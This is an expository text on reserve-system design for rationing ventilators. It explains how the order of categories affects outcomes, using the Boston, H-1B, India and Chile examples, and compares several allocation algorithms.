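Pathak, Persad and colleagues (2022) give a larger example in *Reserve system design for allocation of scarce medical resources in a pandemic*. A hospital has 100 intensive-care beds, which 80 essential workers and 120 other patients need. The two groups are equally ill on average, with the same spread of scores. Without a reserve, the workers would get 40 beds. If the hospital reserves 20 beds for them and fills the other 80 first, the workers get 32 of those 80 and then the 20 reserved beds, for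 a total of 52.

If the hospital fills the reserve first, the 20 workers with the best scores take those beds. The next 30 beds go to other patients, because 30 of them have better scores than any remaining worker. The patients left in the two groups are then evenly matched on score, and workers get 20 of the last 50 beds. Their total is 40, the same as without a reserve. The order alone determines whether 12 of the beds go to workers or to other patients.

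When the reserve comes first, workers do badly in the open competition because those with the best scores have already left the pool and fewer workers remain in it. Economists call the first the selection effect and the second the composition effect.

Which type is better depends on the purpose of the reserve. Pathak, Persad and colleagues recommend an over-and-above reserve where a group deserves an extra boost, and a minimum guarantee where the aim is to keep the group's share from falling below a certain level. US states later used both for COVID-19 vaccines. A committee that wants to reward health workers for the risks they took would probably choose an over-and-above reserve, since a minimum guarantee might give them no benefit. If it only wants to make sure that a disadvantaged group isn't shut out, a minimum guarantee does so while leaving more ventilators for other patients.

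### Earlier categories are more selective

With more than two categories, the committee has many more orders to compare. Pathak and colleagues therefore look at the smallest possible change, which is to swap two neighbouring categories. Suppose category c comes immediately after category c′, and the committee moves c ahead of it. Their Proposition 3 says that the cutoff for c then rises or stays the same. In their notation,

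f_c(c first) ranks at or above f_c(c second) in π_c,

where π_c is the category's ranking and f_c its highest possible cutoff.

Swapping c and c′ doesn't affect the categories before them, so the same patients are waiting when the officer reaches the pair. The officer fills c from all of these patients if it comes first, but only from those who remain after c′ has used its units if it comes second. A larger pool can raise the rank of the last patient to receive a unit from c but can't lower it. The proof holds even if the two categories rank patients on unrelated grounds, such as SOFA score and age.

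In the six-ventilator example, each category is more selective when it comes first than when it comes second. The reserve's cutoff is P4 when it comes first and P9 when it comes second, and the unreserved category's cutoffs are P4 and P6, respectively.

A group does not always do better when its category comes later, because its members can also get units from other categories. A nurse can get an unreserved unit, and under a soft reserve she may even get one from a category meant for another group. The number of nurses who receive ventilators depends on the competition for all of these units, and a cutoff describes the competition for only one category's units.

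### With one preferential category, later is never worse

Dur, Kominers and colleagues (2018), in *Reserve Design*, established how the order of categories affects who receives a unit when there is a single preferential category. Their paper is about school places, which they fill one at a time, but the argument also applies to ventilators. They swap a reserved unit with an unreserved one that comes immediately after it. Every beneficiary who received a unit before the swap still receives one, and no non-beneficiary gains one.

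When the officer reaches the two units, the effect of their order depends on whether the patient at the top of the baseline order is a health worker. If she is not, she gets the unreserved unit and the best-placed health worker gets the reserved one, whichever unit comes first. If she is, she gets the first unit. When that unit is reserved, the second is open to everyone and may go to a patient who is not a health worker. When it is unreserved, the second goes to another health worker.

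The swap therefore replaces at most one other patient with one health worker. Later units can change who these two patients are, or remove the difference, but they can't make it larger. Moving a whole reserve to the end is a series of such swaps, none of which takes a ventilator away from a health worker who would have had one.

Dur and colleagues also show that turning an unreserved unit into a reserved one has the same kind of effect. A committee can help a group either by enlarging its reserve or by processing the reserve later, so the size of the reserve alone doesn't determine how much help the group gets.

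### When moving a category earlier helps its beneficiaries

The result can fail when there are several preferential categories. Pathak and colleagues show this with seven patients, i1 to i7 in baseline order, and six categories of one unit each. Category A is for i1, i3 and i6, category B for i2 and i5, and category C for i4 and i7. Categories D and E are for groups that include none of these patients, and the sixth category is unreserved. All the reserves are soft, so the units in D and E go to whoever is highest in the baseline order.

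The left half of the table shows what happens when D comes first and A second. In the right half, the committee has swapped them.

| Step | D before A | Patient | A before D | Patient |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | D | i1 | A | i1 |
| 2 | A | i3 | D | i2 |
| 3 | B | i2 | B | i5 |
| 4 | E | i4 | E | i3 |
| 5 | C | i7 | C | i4 |
| 6 | Unreserved | i5 | Unreserved | i6 |

Two of A's beneficiaries, i1 and i3, receive units when A comes second, and all three do when A comes first. Moving the category earlier helps the group it was meant for, and i6 receives a unit instead of i7.

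Putting A first instead of D changes who is still waiting when the officer reaches the later categories. With D first, i1 and i3 already have units by the time the officer reaches E, so E's unit goes to i4. C's unit then goes to i7, the only member of C's group still waiting. With A first, D's unit goes to i2 and B's to i5. i3 is still waiting when the officer reaches E, so i3 gets E's unit and i4 gets C's. The last unit is unreserved and goes to i6, who ranks above i7. Proposition 3 still holds because A's cutoff has risen from i3 to i1, making A harder to get into, even though A's group gained a unit from another category.

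This example uses six categories, and Proposition 4 of Pathak and colleagues shows that no example of the same kind can use fewer. The proposition assumes that the reserves are soft, that all rankings come from one baseline order, that there are at most five categories including the unreserved one, and that no patient is a beneficiary of more than one preferential category. Under these assumptions, if the committee moves a preferential category ahead of the one just before it, every beneficiary of that category who receives a unit after the move would also have received one without it.

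Few hospitals would want more than five categories, but the condition that nobody belongs to two groups is harder to meet. Without it, the result can fail with only three categories. Suppose a hospital has one ventilator reserved for health workers, one reserved for disabled patients and one unreserved, which it allocates last. Four patients each need a ventilator. In baseline order, they are Ana, a disabled nurse; Ben, a nurse who is not disabled; Carl, who belongs to neither group; and Dina, another disabled nurse.

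If the health workers' unit comes first, Ana gets it, Dina gets the unit for disabled patients, and Ben gets the unreserved one, so all three nurses receive ventilators. If the unit for disabled patients comes first, Ana gets it, Ben gets the health workers' unit, and the unreserved unit goes to Carl, who ranks above Dina. Health workers as a group therefore do better here when their category comes earlier. A committee with overlapping groups can't rely on the rule that a group does better when its category comes later, and would have to work through plausible sets of patients to see who is treated under each order.

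### Categories with unrelated rankings

A committee may want categories that rank patients differently, for instance one by SOFA score and another by age. Counting beneficiaries then makes little sense, because every patient has a place in both rankings. In *The Role of Precedence Order in Matching with Multi-Criteria Admissions*, Noda and Yago (2026) study colleges that fill some places by one criterion and some by another. They instead assess the whole admitted class by each criterion. A class improves on a criterion if an applicant who ranks higher by that criterion replaces someone in it.

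The main result for a single college concerns the order of its last two blocks of places, each filled by a different criterion. Judged by either criterion, the final class is at least as good when that criterion's block is filled last, however much the two rankings disagree. Applicants who are strong on both criteria usually take places in the earlier block, which leaves places in the later block for people who are strong on its criterion alone.

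Suppose a hospital has two ventilators, one allocated by SOFA score and the other by age. One patient ranks first by both measures, a second ranks next by SOFA score, and a third ranks next by age. If the hospital fills the SOFA unit first, the top patient gets it and the third patient gets the age unit. If it fills the age unit first, the top patient gets that one and the second patient gets the SOFA unit. A hospital that cares most about SOFA scores should therefore fill the SOFA unit last.

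The result doesn't extend to blocks that are followed by another block. Noda and Yago find that the comparison can reverse with three criteria, even if all three rankings come from a common underlying order. This is compatible with Proposition 4, which concerns only whether a category's beneficiaries receive units, not who else does.

The comparison can also fail with two criteria when many colleges admit students together through deferred acceptance. Changing the order at one college changes which students it rejects. Those students apply elsewhere and displace others, some of whom may then apply to the first college. Noda and Yago prove that this feedback becomes negligible in large markets under certain regularity conditions. It does not arise when a hospital allocates ventilators among a fixed set of its own patients.

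### Boston's walk-zone places

Boston's school authorities adopted a minimum guarantee without understanding how the order of the categories would affect admissions. After the city stopped using racial criteria in school admissions in 1999, some residents wanted to return to neighbourhood schools and others to keep free choice across the city. The school committee compromised by giving children from each school's walk zone, the area around the school, priority for half its places and opening the other half to everyone. Lottery numbers broke ties.

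Local children's share of the intake at popular schools stayed around 50 per cent, when it should have been well over half because they had half the places reserved and a chance at the rest. Dur and colleagues traced this to the system filling the walk-zone places first. Their example is a school with 100 places, 100 applicants from the walk zone and 100 from elsewhere, where each group has 50 of the best 100 lottery numbers. Filling the walk-zone places first admits 50 local children, the same as with no reserve, while filling the open places first admits 75.

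They then reran Boston's admissions for 2009 to 2012 under different rules, using the families' actual preferences and lottery numbers. For the first year of kindergarten, with 8,333 applicants, these were the shares who received a place at a school in their walk zone:

| Rule | Share placed in a walk-zone school |
|---|---|
| No walk-zone priority | 46.2% |
| Half the places reserved, filled first | 46.6% |
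| Boston's actual system | 47.2% |
| Half the places reserved, filled last | 54.8% |
| Walk-zone priority for every place | 57.4% |

Boston's system changed the outcome for only 3 per cent of these applicants, compared with no priority. Filling the open places first would have placed 691 more children in walk-zone schools than filling the reserve first. Giving walk-zone children priority for every place, rather than for none, would have placed 938 more, so changing the order alone would have had about three-quarters as large an effect. With the open places filled first, a reserve of between 5 and 10 per cent would have achieved roughly what Boston's 50 per cent reserve did.

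Dur and colleagues also tested how much of the problem came from the selection effect. They drew new lottery numbers for the open places, so that local children who had missed a reserved place no longer competed with their earlier bad numbers. With the reserve still filled first, the share of children in walk-zone schools rose only from 46.6 to 48.4 per cent, so most of the gap remained. Using two lotteries also left slightly more children without any place.

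According to Sönmez, neighbourhood priority was effectively lost from 2005 to 2013. When the economists explained the problem during a citywide debate on school choice, supporters of neighbourhood schools were angry that their half of the compromise had achieved so little. Supporters of choice wanted to keep the existing order or drop the reserve. In 2013 the superintendent, Carol Johnson, proposed dropping the reserve, partly because it had not worked as intended and partly because a new system would already limit families to schools fairly close to home. The city did so for the 2013–14 school year.

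A judge in India had noticed the same issue decades earlier, warning in a Supreme Court case on reserved jobs that the "top creamy layer" of a disadvantaged group would take the benefits and leave nothing for its weakest members. Many Indian engineering colleges avoid this by giving a regular place to any applicant from a disadvantaged group who qualifies for one on merit, which keeps the reserved places for others.

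### The H-1B visa lottery

American work visas show how an order can change for administrative reasons with little public notice. In 2004 Congress capped H-1B visas, which go to skilled foreign workers, at 85,000 a year and reserved 20,000 of them for people with advanced degrees from US universities. The law did not specify which part officials should fill first. Pathak, Rees-Jones and Sönmez (2025), in *Immigration Lottery Design*, identified the procedures that satisfy the law's main requirements and found that the choice among them could shift as many as 14,000 visas in an average year to or from applicants with advanced degrees.

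In 2019 the Department of Homeland Security changed the procedure for allocating H-1B visas to give more of them to people with advanced degrees, as the National Bureau of Economic Research explains in *Lottery Design Principles and H-1B Visa Allocation*. Of all the procedures that meet the law's main requirements, the new one favoured this group the most. But two earlier changes had larger effects, according to *Immigration Lottery Design*. Officials had altered such details of the procedure for logistical convenience, and the public mostly did not notice.

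### An experiment on public understanding

Boston and the visa lottery suggest that people overlook the order, but neither case shows what those involved believed. Pathak, Rees-Jones and Sönmez tested this directly in *Reversing Reserves* (2020). In December 2019 and January 2020, they asked 1,013 members of a national American survey panel to make six choices, each between two reserve systems. Some read about school places and others about work visas.

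In the school version, 100 Blue and 100 Green students compete for 100 places, with random lottery numbers. The participant belongs to the colour the school wants to favour. One policy reserves between 40 and 60 places for that colour and fills them last. The other reserves a different number and fills them first. After the six choices, the researchers picked one at random, simulated admissions under the policy the participant had chosen, and paid $5 if the participant got in.

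Suppose the first policy reserves 40 places and fills them last. Blue students can expect half of the 60 open places, so they get 30 plus 40, or 70. A reserve filled first gives them more only if it has more than 70 places. Someone who understands the order will therefore choose the reserve filled first only above that size, while someone who thinks only size matters will choose it as soon as it has more than 40.

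The researchers varied the numbers around both points and looked for sudden changes in what people chose. The share who preferred the reserve filled first jumped by 40 percentage points where that reserve became the larger one, but by only 3 where it became the better choice. They conclude that people made about 40 per cent of the decisions by comparing sizes and ignoring the order, and hardly any by the correct rule. Between the two points, where filling the reserve last was always better for them, people chose the worse policy 65 to 79 per cent of the time.

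A smaller group may have known that the order matters but underestimated its effect. The researchers attribute at most 20 per cent of decisions to this mistake, assuming that nobody became less likely to choose a reserve filled first as that reserve grew.

Participants with more education and better scores on cognitive tests were more likely to ignore the order, so lack of ability does not explain the mistake. This is presumably because they had understood everything else and compared the sizes consistently. All participants had also read a step-by-step description of both policies and answered questions about it, with feedback. Two earlier pilots on another online platform gave similar results.

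The task took about eight minutes and the stakes were small, so the 40 per cent figure may not apply to a hospital committee that deliberates for weeks. But the experiment shows that people can misunderstand the effects of a procedure even when it is described accurately. A planner could exploit this. In the example with 100 intensive-care beds, a reserve of 40 filled first would give essential workers no extra beds, while a reserve of 5 filled last would give them three more than they would get with no reserve. Many workers would probably prefer the reserve of 40. A committee should therefore publish the order alongside the size of each reserve, as Dur and colleagues urged in Boston, and say how many patients from each group it expects to treat.

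### Japanese high schools

Some Japanese public high schools now face the same choice. Noda and Yago report that schools in Hokkaido fill about 70 per cent of their places by giving equal weight to examination scores and junior-high-school records. One further block of about 15 per cent emphasises records, another of about 15 per cent emphasises examination scores, and each school decides which of the two to fill first. Because these blocks are filled last, the theorem for a single college applies. For a given set of applicants, a school that wants the class with the strongest examination results should fill the examination block last.

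From the 2028 admissions cycle, schools in Osaka will be able to fill up to half their places using criteria that reflect their own educational mission, before filling the rest by a common score. If everything else stayed the same, filling the mission-based places first could not produce a better class by a school's own criteria than filling them last, and might produce a worse one. The new order may mislead schools, because it seems sensible to apply the most important criterion first. Noda and Yago don't judge the reform as a whole, because it also changes which applicants the schools consider under those criteria and what evidence they use.

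## Patients who qualify for several categories

A nurse who lives in a deprived area belongs to two groups that a committee might want to protect. Under sequential reserve matching, the officer counts her ventilator against whichever of her categories is processed first, without checking who else could have used it. If the reserves are hard, ventilators can then go unused while patients who could have been treated go without.

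Suppose a hospital has two ventilators reserved for health workers and two for residents of deprived areas, and both reserves are hard. Four patients each need a ventilator. M and N are health workers who live in a deprived area, and they rank first and second in both categories. X qualifies only as a health worker, and Y only as a resident of a deprived area.

| Method | Health workers' units | Residents' units | Untreated |
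|---|---|---|---|
| Health workers first | M, N | Y, one idle | X |
| Residents first | X, one idle | M, N | Y |
| Best possible | M, X | N, Y | Nobody |

With either order, the hospital treats three patients, though it could treat all four. Both results are still non-wasteful, because the untreated patient isn't eligible for the idle unit. Deferred acceptance treats all four if M applies to the health workers' category first and N to the residents' category first. Sequential matching can't do this, because it considers everyone for the categories in the same order.

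The committee could split the health workers' reserve, filling one unit before the residents' units and one after. M would get the first unit, N and Y the residents' units, and X the last. But suppose on another day only M belongs to both groups, two patients are only health workers, and one is only a resident. M again takes the first health workers' unit. The resident takes one residents' unit, the other stays idle, and one of the two remaining health workers gets none. Filling the residents' category first would have given all four patients a unit, so the right order depends on which groups the patients belong to.

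Pathak and colleagues give an even smaller example, with one unreserved unit, one unit in a hard reserve and two patients. The first patient in the baseline order is a beneficiary of the reserve and the second is not. If the officer fills the unreserved category first, the beneficiary takes the unreserved unit, and the reserved unit stays idle because the second patient is not eligible for it. An over-and-above hard reserve can therefore waste half the supply even with a single preferential category.

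The loss can't be greater than that. If a patient would get a unit in the best possible allocation but doesn't get one from the officer, the category that would have served her must be full, or the officer would have given her one of its units. Each such patient would therefore get a unit that the officer gave to someone else, so there can't be more of them than there are patients the officer treats. The best allocation thus treats at most twice as many patients as the officer does.

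### Soft reserves and units that miss their group

Soft reserves leave no ventilator idle while anyone is waiting, but a reserved unit may still go to somebody outside its group when a member could have had it. Suppose a fifth patient, Z, belongs to neither group and ranks above X and Y in the baseline order. If the health workers' category comes first, M and N take its units, Y takes a residents' unit, and the last residents' unit goes to Z because Z ranks above X. Only three of the four reserved units go to members of their groups, although the officer could have matched all four to members.

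Pathak and colleagues call a matching *maximal in beneficiary assignment* if it gives reserved units to as many members of the intended groups as possible. In symbols, it maximises

|⋃_{c ≠ u} (μ⁻¹(c) ∩ I_c)|

where u is the unreserved category, μ⁻¹(c) is the set of patients who receive units through category c, and I_c is the set of its beneficiaries. In the example the maximum is four, and neither order reaches it. Together with non-wastefulness, this condition implies Pareto efficiency, meaning that no other matching treats all the same patients and somebody else as well.

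Under hard reserves, the condition is clearly useful because it stops units from going unused. Under soft reserves, however, meeting it by giving the last unit to X instead of Z makes a death more likely if the baseline order reflects expected survival. Pathak and colleagues still favour the condition because the public may object when a reserve misses its target. A committee that created the reserves to help these groups would probably agree, but one that saw the reserves only as insurance might prefer to treat Z.

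### The smart reserve algorithm

To meet the condition, Pathak and colleagues adapted a rule that Sönmez and Yenmez had designed for affirmative action in India. The officer promises patients reserved units without immediately deciding which category each unit will come from. The committee chooses n, the number of unreserved units the officer allocates at the start.

1. The officer calculates the largest number of patients who could each get a reserved unit meant for a group they belong to.
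2. The officer then goes down the baseline order. If any of the n early unreserved units is left, the officer checks whether the patient could take it without lowering the number from step 1 or breaking an earlier promise. If so, she is promised that unit.
3. Otherwise, the officer checks whether she could have a reserved unit meant for one of her groups, on the same two conditions. If so, the officer promises her one. If not, she waits.
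4. After the last patient, the officer chooses categories that keep all the promises. Any spare reserved units, and then the remaining unreserved units, go to the highest-ranked eligible patients still waiting.

If the baseline order is M, N, Z, X, Y and there are no unreserved units, the number in step 1 is four. The officer promises reserved units to M and N, leaves Z waiting because Z belongs to neither group, and promises units to X and Y. X needs a health workers' unit and Y needs a residents' unit, so one of M and N gets a health workers' unit and the other gets a residents' unit.

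The six-ventilator example, with its two-unit reserve for health workers, shows what n controls.

| Unreserved units allocated first | Patients treated | Health workers among them |
|---|---|---|
| 0 or 1 | P1 to P6 | 2 |
| 2 or 3 | P1 to P5, P8 | 3 |
| 4 | P1 to P4, P8, P9 | 4 |

The reserve is an over-and-above reserve if the officer allocates all unreserved units first, a minimum guarantee if the officer allocates them last, and a compromise if the officer allocates some before the reserved units and some after. Pathak and colleagues prove more generally that, among all matchings that meet the three basic requirements and are maximal in beneficiary assignment, the cutoff for unreserved units is highest when the officer allocates all of them first and lowest when all of them come last.

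With the smart reserve algorithm, the committee no longer needs to order the preferential categories. In the earlier example of Ana, Ben, Carl and Dina, sequential matching gave a ventilator to Dina or Carl depending on whether the health workers' unit or the disabled patients' unit came first. The choice of n now determines which of them gets a ventilator. Carl does if the unreserved unit comes last, and Dina does if it comes first.

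For a given n, the rules determine who gets a unit, but not always which preferential category each unit comes from. Two hospitals that treat the same patients could therefore publish different cutoffs for those categories.

The algorithm also needs a common baseline order, because the officer makes promises by going down a single list. With a common order, there is always a best way to make full use of the reserves. If we list the patients treated this way from highest to lowest, each ranks at least as high as the patient in the same position under any other full use. Doğan and colleagues show that there may be no best way when the reserves rank people differently. In their example, whatever single list a school adopts, some set of applicants leaves it with no best choice that both fills the reserves as far as possible and respects priorities.

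### Rejecting patients from the bottom of a list

A committee that ranks health workers by SOFA score and residents by age therefore needs another method. In 2021, Aziz and Brandl proposed the Reverse Rejecting rule, in which the officer decides whom to turn away instead of whom to accept. They revised it in *Efficient and Fair Healthcare Rationing* (2024). The rule treats all categories alike and assumes hard reserves.

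The officer needs a list of all the patients, in any order, such as by overall need or by lottery. The officer calculates the largest number of units that eligible patients could use, then goes up the list from the bottom. For each patient, the officer checks whether the hospital could still use that many units without her and everyone already rejected, and without giving a unit to anyone whom one of these patients outranks in that unit's category. If so, the officer rejects her; otherwise, the officer keeps her. Everyone kept gets a unit.

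Aziz and Brandl illustrate this with four patients and two categories of one unit each, which could be for health workers and residents. The first category ranks patient 1 first, then 4, then 2, and patient 3 is not eligible. The second ranks patient 1 above 3, and patients 2 and 4 are not eligible. The working list is 1, 2, 3, 4.

| Patient considered | Can the hospital still use both units without this patient? | Decision |
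|---|---|---|
| 4 | Yes, by treating 1 as a health worker and 3 as a resident | Reject |
| 3 | No, because 2 ranks below 4, who has no unit, and only 1 is left | Keep |
| 2 | Yes, by treating 1 and 3 as before | Reject |
| 1 | No, because only 3 is left | Keep |

Patient 1 gets the health workers' unit and patient 3 the residents' unit. (The 2024 version of the example ties patients 1 and 4 in the first category, which doesn't change the result.)

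The rule respects eligibility and priorities and uses as many units as possible. A patient who moves up in a category's ranking never loses a unit as a result. The calculation is fast because the officer needs to work out the largest possible allocation only about once per patient.

But the choice of working list can change who is treated. If patient 3 were at the bottom instead of patient 4, the officer would reject 3 and treat 1 and 4, which also uses both units and respects priorities. Aziz and Brandl prove that every allocation that respects eligibility and priorities and uses as many units as possible comes from some working list. If all the categories share a baseline order, that order is the natural list. Otherwise, the committee has to justify another list or draw one at random.

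Aziz and Brandl also combined their rule with the smart reserve algorithm. The combination lets a committee allocate some unreserved units first and others last, while the preferential categories rank patients independently. To make the reserves soft, the officer gives any leftover units to untreated patients in baseline order.

### Whether patients gain by hiding their eligibility

Hospitals often learn a patient's job or address from the patient, so a rule should not leave patients worse off for reporting these truthfully. Sequential matching and the Reverse Rejecting rule both meet this standard.

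If the officer rejects a nurse, she would still have been rejected had she hidden her job. The officer decides first on the patients below her on the working list, and those decisions would have been the same, because the hospital could fill its units without her either way. When the officer reached her, the allocation that let the officer reject her would still be possible, and she would have fewer grounds for objecting to it because she would outrank fewer people.

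A patient who hides a category she qualifies for can still affect other patients. If patient 4 in the example hides her eligibility for the health workers' unit, patient 2 no longer ranks below a rejected patient there. The hospital can then manage without patient 3 by treating 1 as a resident and 2 as a health worker, so 2 gets a ventilator and 3 loses one. Patient 4 gains nothing herself, but she would have a reason to lie if 2 were her husband. Aziz and Brandl prove that an untreated patient can't change the outcome in this way for anyone below her on the working list.

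About 1.3 million students apply for 34,000 places at India's technical colleges, which reserve 27 per cent of places for a group called Other Backward Classes. A 2008 Supreme Court judgment requires any of these reserved places that stay empty to go to other applicants, but it doesn't specify how. Under a procedure adopted in 2015, the authorities run the whole admission process, turn the empty reserved places into open ones, and repeat this until no reserved places are left empty. *How to De-reserve Reserves* (Aygün and Turhan, 2021) shows that students can gain under this procedure by not declaring that they belong to the group.

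In a small example, one college has a single open place and another has a single place reserved for a group. Asha, who belongs to the group, prefers the first college. Rohan, who doesn't, prefers the second but has a higher score than Asha at the first. If Asha declares her membership, Rohan can't have the reserved place, so he takes the open one and she gets the reserved one, and neither gets their first choice. If she hides it, nobody is eligible for the reserved place, so the authorities turn it into an open one. In the next run, Rohan takes that place and Asha gets her first choice.

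Aygün and Turhan's mechanism lets each college release its own unused reserved places as it chooses among applicants. The second college would then admit Rohan straight away, and Asha would get her first choice without hiding her membership. Aygün and Turhan prove that declaring membership never hurts a student under this mechanism. Asha's incentive to hide her membership depends on her preferring one college to another, so a patient who only wants a ventilator would not have that incentive.

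### The SCU rule

Sun (2025), in *A Fair and Optimal Approach to Sequential Health Rationing*, objects that the Reverse Rejecting rule depends on a working list and that there is no clear way to choose one. Sun instead proposes the Sequential Category Updating (SCU) rule, which again fills categories in a fixed order but has the officer look ahead before each decision.

The officer first calculates the maximum number of patients the hospital can treat and the maximum number who can receive units from preferential categories. One allocation can always reach both maximums. The officer then goes down the first category's ranking and gives a patient a unit only if some complete allocation that includes this assignment and all earlier decisions still reaches both maximums. Otherwise, the officer passes over the patient for now and considers her again in later categories.

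If the officer allocates units to M, N, X and Y starting with the health workers' category, M gets the first unit. The officer gives the second to X instead of N, because giving it to N would leave X with nothing. N and Y then get the residents' units. If the officer starts with the residents' category, Y gets the unit that N would have taken, and N gets a health workers' unit later. All four patients get ventilators under either order.

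Sun compares five rules in a table of twelve properties and reports that only SCU has all twelve. SCU does have all twelve if the order of the categories is strict, but the choice of properties favours SCU in several ways.

Two of the properties concern consistency, meaning that the same data always give the same result. The Reverse Rejecting rule fails one of them only because Aziz and Brandl let the officer choose any suitable assignment of categories in the last step. A fixed tie-breaking rule would solve this. Sun allows one for deferred acceptance in a footnote, but not for the Reverse Rejecting rule.

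SCU does not depend on a baseline order of patients, but it needs an order of categories instead. In Aziz and Brandl's four-patient example, SCU treats patients 1 and 3 if the health workers' category comes first, and patients 1 and 4 if the residents' category does. The Reverse Rejecting rule produces the same two results under different baseline orders. The committee therefore still has to choose between patients 3 and 4, although an order of categories may be easier to debate in public than an order of patients.

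When the categories share a baseline order, ignoring it can leave a patient without a ventilator while a lower-ranked patient gets one. Suppose one ventilator is reserved for health workers and one for residents. Eve belongs to both groups and ranks first, Finn is only a resident and ranks second, and Gus is only a health worker and ranks third. If the residents' category comes first, SCU gives its ventilator to Eve, because Gus can still use the other one. Finn goes without, although he ranks above Gus and would have had a ventilator if Eve had taken the one for health workers. The smart reserve algorithm gives the ventilators to Eve and Finn, as does the Reverse Rejecting rule with the baseline order as its working list.

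Putting the health workers' category first would help Finn but could hurt Gus on another day. If Hana, a resident who ranks below Gus, replaces Finn that day, Eve gets the health workers' unit, Hana gets the residents' unit, and Gus gets none. Neither fixed order of the two categories gives units to the two highest-ranked patients on both days.

Another advantage of SCU, which Sun doesn't list, is that a patient who gets no unit can't change anyone's result by hiding some of her eligibility. The final allocation doesn't use her, so it would still be available to justify every acceptance. Hiding eligibility only removes possible allocations, so the officer would still pass over the same people. Patient 4 therefore can't help patient 2 by hiding her eligibility, which she could do under the Reverse Rejecting rule.

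Sun also claims that only SCU's matching has a certain set of these properties, which is slightly too strong. If a single patient is waiting and qualifies for two preferential categories, giving her a unit from the later one also meets Sun's conditions. She gets a unit either way, and only the category it comes from differs.

Sun also offers a faster rule. The officer starts from any allocation that treats as many patients as possible, then lets each untreated patient displace someone who ranks below her in a category. This rule requires calculating the maximum only once, but the result depends on the starting allocation. Speed could matter for a national programme, but a hospital with a few dozen patients has little reason to choose a rule for its speed.

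### Grouping categories that share a ranking

Finn is harmed because Eve is assigned to a category too early. Doğan and colleagues avoid this by grouping categories that use the same criterion into classes. A school takes the classes in a fixed order and admits people through a class as a whole before deciding which category each person's place counts against. It keeps each choice only if it can still make the fullest possible use of its reserves.

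If the categories for health workers and residents form one class, the officer chooses Eve and Finn on the first day and Eve and Gus on the second. If every class has only one category, the method allocates reserved places the same way SCU does. If all places share one ranking and the reserves form one class, it selects the same people as the rule on which Pathak and colleagues based their smart reserve algorithm. A committee could therefore use the method when only some of its categories share a ranking, but it would have to decide which categories to group as well as how to order the classes.

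Doğan and colleagues measured overlap in Chile's school admissions, where some programmes reserve places both for high achievers and for disadvantaged pupils. They used public data to reconstruct all 3.8 million assignments made between 2017 and 2025, and found 127 cases of a programme using both reserves in a given year. In these cases, about 35 per cent of the applicants who qualified for at least one reserve qualified for both. In 121 of the cases, no single ranking could represent the priorities of both reserves.

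In 25 of the 127 cases, the programme filled fewer reserved places than it could have, for a total shortfall of 285. Most of the shortfall came from which places the admitted pupils were counted against. For 264 of the places, the programme had rejected no one whose admission would have filled more of its reserves.

The order of the reserves made a large difference. If the places for disadvantaged pupils had been filled first, reversing the order actually used, 104 cases would have fallen short by a total of 962 places. Up to 591 of these could have involved pupils who missed a place at the programme. Chilean law prescribes neither order, so it did not ensure the smaller number of failures that occurred under the order used.

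An adapted version of their method removes these failures under either order. Under Chile's order, it would have changed the assigned programme for only 89 applicants over the nine years, counting a person who applied in two years as two applicants.

Even when no place is wasted, the order of the reserves affects who gets in. Doğan and colleagues prove that, with two reserves, putting one earlier never reduces access to reserved places for people who qualify only for the other, since people who qualify for both tend to use the earlier one. The proof covers one school with a fixed set of applicants, but the Chilean data show a similar pattern across the whole system. Under their adapted method, switching the order changed which programme 1,185 applicants were assigned to. Among those who qualified for only one reserve, more than 81 per cent in each group did better when the other reserve came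 first.

### Processing the categories at the same time

If any order of categories favours somebody, the officer could try not to use one. In *Processing Reserves Simultaneously* (2021), David Delacrétaz proposed drawing equally on all of a patient's categories. Yılmaz calls this condition category neutrality in *Equity In Allocating Identical Objects Through Reserve Categories* (2023). A patient who qualifies for two categories has an equal chance of receiving her ventilator from each.

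M and N would each use half a unit from both categories, leaving one unit for X and one for Y, so all four patients would receive ventilators. In Aziz and Brandl's four-patient example, patient 1 uses half of each unit, and patients 3 and 4 each have a 50 per cent chance of getting the other ventilator. A coin toss replaces the working list or the order of categories. Under hard reserves, a patient's total chance of getting a ventilator is the same in every allocation that is efficient, respects priorities and meets category neutrality.

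Equal use of the categories doesn't give patients equal chances. Suppose the health worker and resident categories have one unit each, and one patient ranks first in both. Two health workers tie for second in their category, and one resident is second in the other. The first patient uses half of each unit. The two health workers share the remaining half of theirs, so each has a 25 per cent chance, while the resident has a 50 per cent chance.

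Yılmaz proposes equalising the patients' chances instead. Each patient starts with the largest chance that any single category would give her. The officer then raises the lowest chances first, as far as priorities and the supply allow. In this example, the first patient is certain to get a ventilator and the other three each have a one-third chance. The officer picks one of the three at random to receive a ventilator and gives the first patient the unit from the other category.

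The officer has to raise the chances step by step because, as Yılmaz shows, the most equal allocation may not exist, and where it does, it may still treat patients with identical claims differently. Economists often call an allocation the most equal if, for every number k, the k worst-off people together get at least as much as the k worst-off would under any alternative. The stepwise rule treats patients with identical claims equally, and it gives one patient a lower chance than another only when the priorities justify the difference.

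### What the alternatives cost in simplicity

Staff can carry out sequential matching with a sorted list for each category. The other rules require checking whole allocations or calculating probabilities, which would be impractical by hand for fifty patients, so a hospital would need software and a backup plan in case it fails. What a committee has to decide and defend also depends on the rule.

| Rule | Decisions beyond category sizes and rankings | Hardest result to explain |
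|---|---|---|
| Sequential matching | Order of all categories | An idle unit, or a reserved unit that misses its group |
| Smart reserves | A common baseline order and the number of early unreserved units | Why preferential cutoffs could have been different |
| Reverse Rejecting | A working list of patients | Why the list decides between people with good claims |
| SCU | Order of all categories | Why the officer passed over a higher-ranked patient in one category |
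| Classes of categories | Which categories to group, and their order | The same, and why some categories form a group |
| Simultaneous or egalitarian | Whether to equalise the use of categories or patients' chances | Why a draw decided the outcome |

The first five of these rules respect eligibility and priorities and are non-wasteful, so by the theorem on cutoffs a hospital can still publish cutoffs that families can check without knowing anything about the software. The cutoffs don't show whether the hospital could have treated more people, but under hard reserves a short proof can show this.

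If an allocation treats as many patients as possible, the hospital can sort its categories into two sets so that every patient eligible for a category in the first set has a unit from that set, and every unit in the second set is in use. Anyone still waiting is eligible only for categories in the second set, and no rearrangement could free a unit there. No such sorting exists when M and N take both health workers' units and a residents' unit stays idle. The residents' category has to go in the first set because it has an idle unit. M and N are eligible for it but hold health workers' units, so the health workers' category has to go in the first set too. This breaks the first set's condition, because X is eligible for the health workers' category but has no ventilator.

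## Patients who arrive while ventilators are in use

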